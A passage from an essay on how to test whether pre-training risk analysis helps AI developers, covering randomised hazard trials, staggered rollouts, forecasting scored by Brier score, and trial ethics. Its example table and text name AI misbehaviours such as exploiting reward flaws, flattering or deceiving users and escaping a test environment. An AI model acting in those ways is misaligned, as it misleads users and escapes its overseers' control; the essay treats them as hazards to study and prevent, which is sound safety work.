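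Randomising hazards within a run makes the best use of scarce large runs. Before training, the developer lists 40 types of hazard, pairs those of similar severity and tosses a coin to decide which of each pair gets two weeks of threat modelling and trials on small models. The other gets the usual two days. Later, testers who don't know which hazards got the longer analysis spend equal time on every type. Both groups of hazards share the same developer, model and monitoring.

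If 20% of the hazard types with standard analysis led to an incident and deep analysis halved that, the study would need about 196 types in each group. Ten runs would be enough if the results for different hazards were independent. The main weakness is that safeguards built for one hazard, such as stronger network isolation, can also protect against others, which makes deep analysis look less useful than it is. The design also can't measure how well planners find hazards missing from the list.

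METR's studies of programmers show how such an experiment can work and how it can fail. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomly allowed or banned AI tools on 246 tasks by 16 developers. The developers expected the tools to save 24% of their time and afterwards believed they had saved 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with the tools. A safety team could be just as wrong about whether planning helped.

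In a survey for the follow-up study, 30% to 50% of the developers told METR (2026) that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was banned. Safety staff might similarly leave a worrying hazard off the list, or secretly give it extra study after the draw assigns it to standard analysis. The AI developer should finalize the list before the draw and count every hazard in its assigned group, whatever the staff did afterwards.

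A company that intends to introduce deep analysis everywhere could do so a few teams at a time, in random order. Brown and Lilford (2006), in *The stepped wedge trial design*, recommend this where people expect a measure to do more good than harm, or where it can't reach everyone at once. With 12 teams, four might start in each of the second, third and fourth quarters.

The main weakness of a staggered rollout is that incident rates can also change over time for other reasons. If more capable models raise the number of incidents by 50% while the new process cuts it by a third, comparing each team before and after the change will show no effect. In *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial*, Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues (2015) therefore advise researchers to also report comparisons between groups in the same period. Engineers who move between teams can also spread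 the new habits, which narrows the difference between teams that have started and those still waiting.

Experiments with small models can be repeated far more often. Researchers could give several hundred teams the same assignment, with flaws hidden in the data and the scoring code. Half would have to analyse the risks first. Every team would have the same total budget of time and computing power, so planning would leave less of both for repairs. Unlike the training experiments described earlier, this one would test whether planners find the hazard and choose the right measure.

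*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tried to predict from a model's training data whether specific misbehaviours would emerge, and they did in about 22% of its test cases. If planning halved that rate, a study would need about 175 models in each group to detect the difference. At 20,000 chip-hours per model, as in the *Alignment Pretraining* experiments, and $2 per chip-hour, training all 350 would cost $14m. Fine-tuning an existing model would be much cheaper. But small models can't do some of the things that make large ones dangerous, and flaws planted for the study may be easier to find than natural ones.

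Pooling records requires no change to how developers work. Researchers would compare each developer's well-prepared runs with its badly prepared ones, which removes the effect of lasting differences between companies. To compare runs of similar risk, they would still need an independent estimate of each run's risk, made before anyone decides how much analysis it gets. Even then, the better-planned runs may also have had better teams, which could explain fewer incidents or less rework.

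Researchers could check an outcome that risk analysis shouldn't affect, such as the rate of chip failures. If well-prepared runs also have fewer of those, general competence probably explains part of the link between planning and fewer safety incidents. Developers could make their incident data more comparable by testing each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this with their public models in 2025, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025).

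### Scoring forecasts written before the run

A forecasting study can produce results sooner, because every run provides many predictions. Before training, analysts write down the probability of each hazard. Afterwards, researchers calculate the Brier score, named after a US Weather Bureau employee who proposed it for weather forecasts (Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*). The score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Here is an invented example:

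| Hazard | Forecast | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model exploits a flaw in its rewards | 0.7 | Yes | 0.09 |
| Model flatters users | 0.3 | No | 0.09 |
| Model deceives users | 0.2 | No | 0.04 |
| Model gets out of its test environment | 0.1 | No | 0.01 |
| Model reveals personal data | 0.1 | No | 0.01 |
| **Average (Brier score)** | | | **0.048** |

Someone who knew only that one hazard in five usually happens, and forecast 0.2 every time, would score 0.16. A forecast of 0.5 every time would score 0.25, which is too easy to beat when most hazards don't happen. The fairest comparison is with a second group of analysts who get the same description of the run but only the usual two days to study it.

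*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) notes that the Brier score also rewards honesty. If an analyst believes a hazard has a 30% chance of happening, forecasting 0.3 gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Understating the chance as 0.1 gives 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25, which is worse.

A successful warning can get a bad score, though. If analysts forecast a 70% chance that a reward flaw will cause a problem, and an engineer then fixes the flaw, the problem doesn't happen and the forecast's squared error is 0.49. To avoid this, analysts should forecast what would happen without the fix, and the developer can test that forecast by training a small model with the flaw still in place.

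Rare hazards barely affect the average score. If an event happens 5% of the time, always forecasting 0.05 gives an expected score of 0.0475, so even perfect foresight could improve it by only that much. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends also calculating a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. Researchers should also score the most serious hazards separately.

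The main weakness of a forecasting study is that it tests only whether analysts foresee hazards. Even if they do, the company may ignore the forecast or choose a measure that doesn't work. Poor forecasts would still be strong evidence against front-loading, because developers can't plan for hazards their analysts don't recognise, except through general precautions such as isolation.

### Withholding analysis from serious hazards

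Hargreaves and colleagues argue that researchers who delay a measure mainly to study it need real uncertainty about whether it works. It is uncertain whether two weeks of threat modelling works better than two days, but not whether checking the network settings around a model that can hack other companies is worthwhile. A trial should therefore compare deep analysis with the developer's normal standard, never with no analysis, and any hazard that could kill people or seriously harm outsiders should get deep analysis without being randomly assigned.

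Limited capacity makes a lottery easier to justify. OSHA could not inspect every hazardous workplace on its list, so it allocated some inspections at random. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) found that each inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over the next five years. An AI developer whose specialists have time for only 20 of 40 moderate hazards would have to leave the other 20 with standard analysis even without a study.

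Random choice still directs some deep analysis to hazards where it does less good. Johnson and colleagues calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections would do the most good. If a developer has good reason to think that one hazard needs deep analysis more than another, it should give that hazard priority and randomise only among hazards it can't rank.

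Users and outside companies also haven't agreed to take part. Random assignment could be limited to faults that affect only the developer, such as a reward error that wastes a week of training, but the study would then measure rework better than harm. In wider trials, an independent board should see the incident data as it arrives and be able to end the study early.

For the most serious hazards, researchers can test the safeguards instead of waiting for harm. Bayona and colleagues measured the share of high-energy hazards on construction sites, such as suspended loads, that had a control that would work even if someone made a mistake. Organisations with a higher share had fewer serious injuries and deaths over long periods. An AI developer could analyse each of its most serious hazards in depth, so that nobody goes without protection, then ask testers to attack the safeguards from both the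 original plan and the revised one without telling them which is which. If the testers defeat 12 of the 20 original safeguards but only five of the revised ones, the analysis has probably improved the plan.
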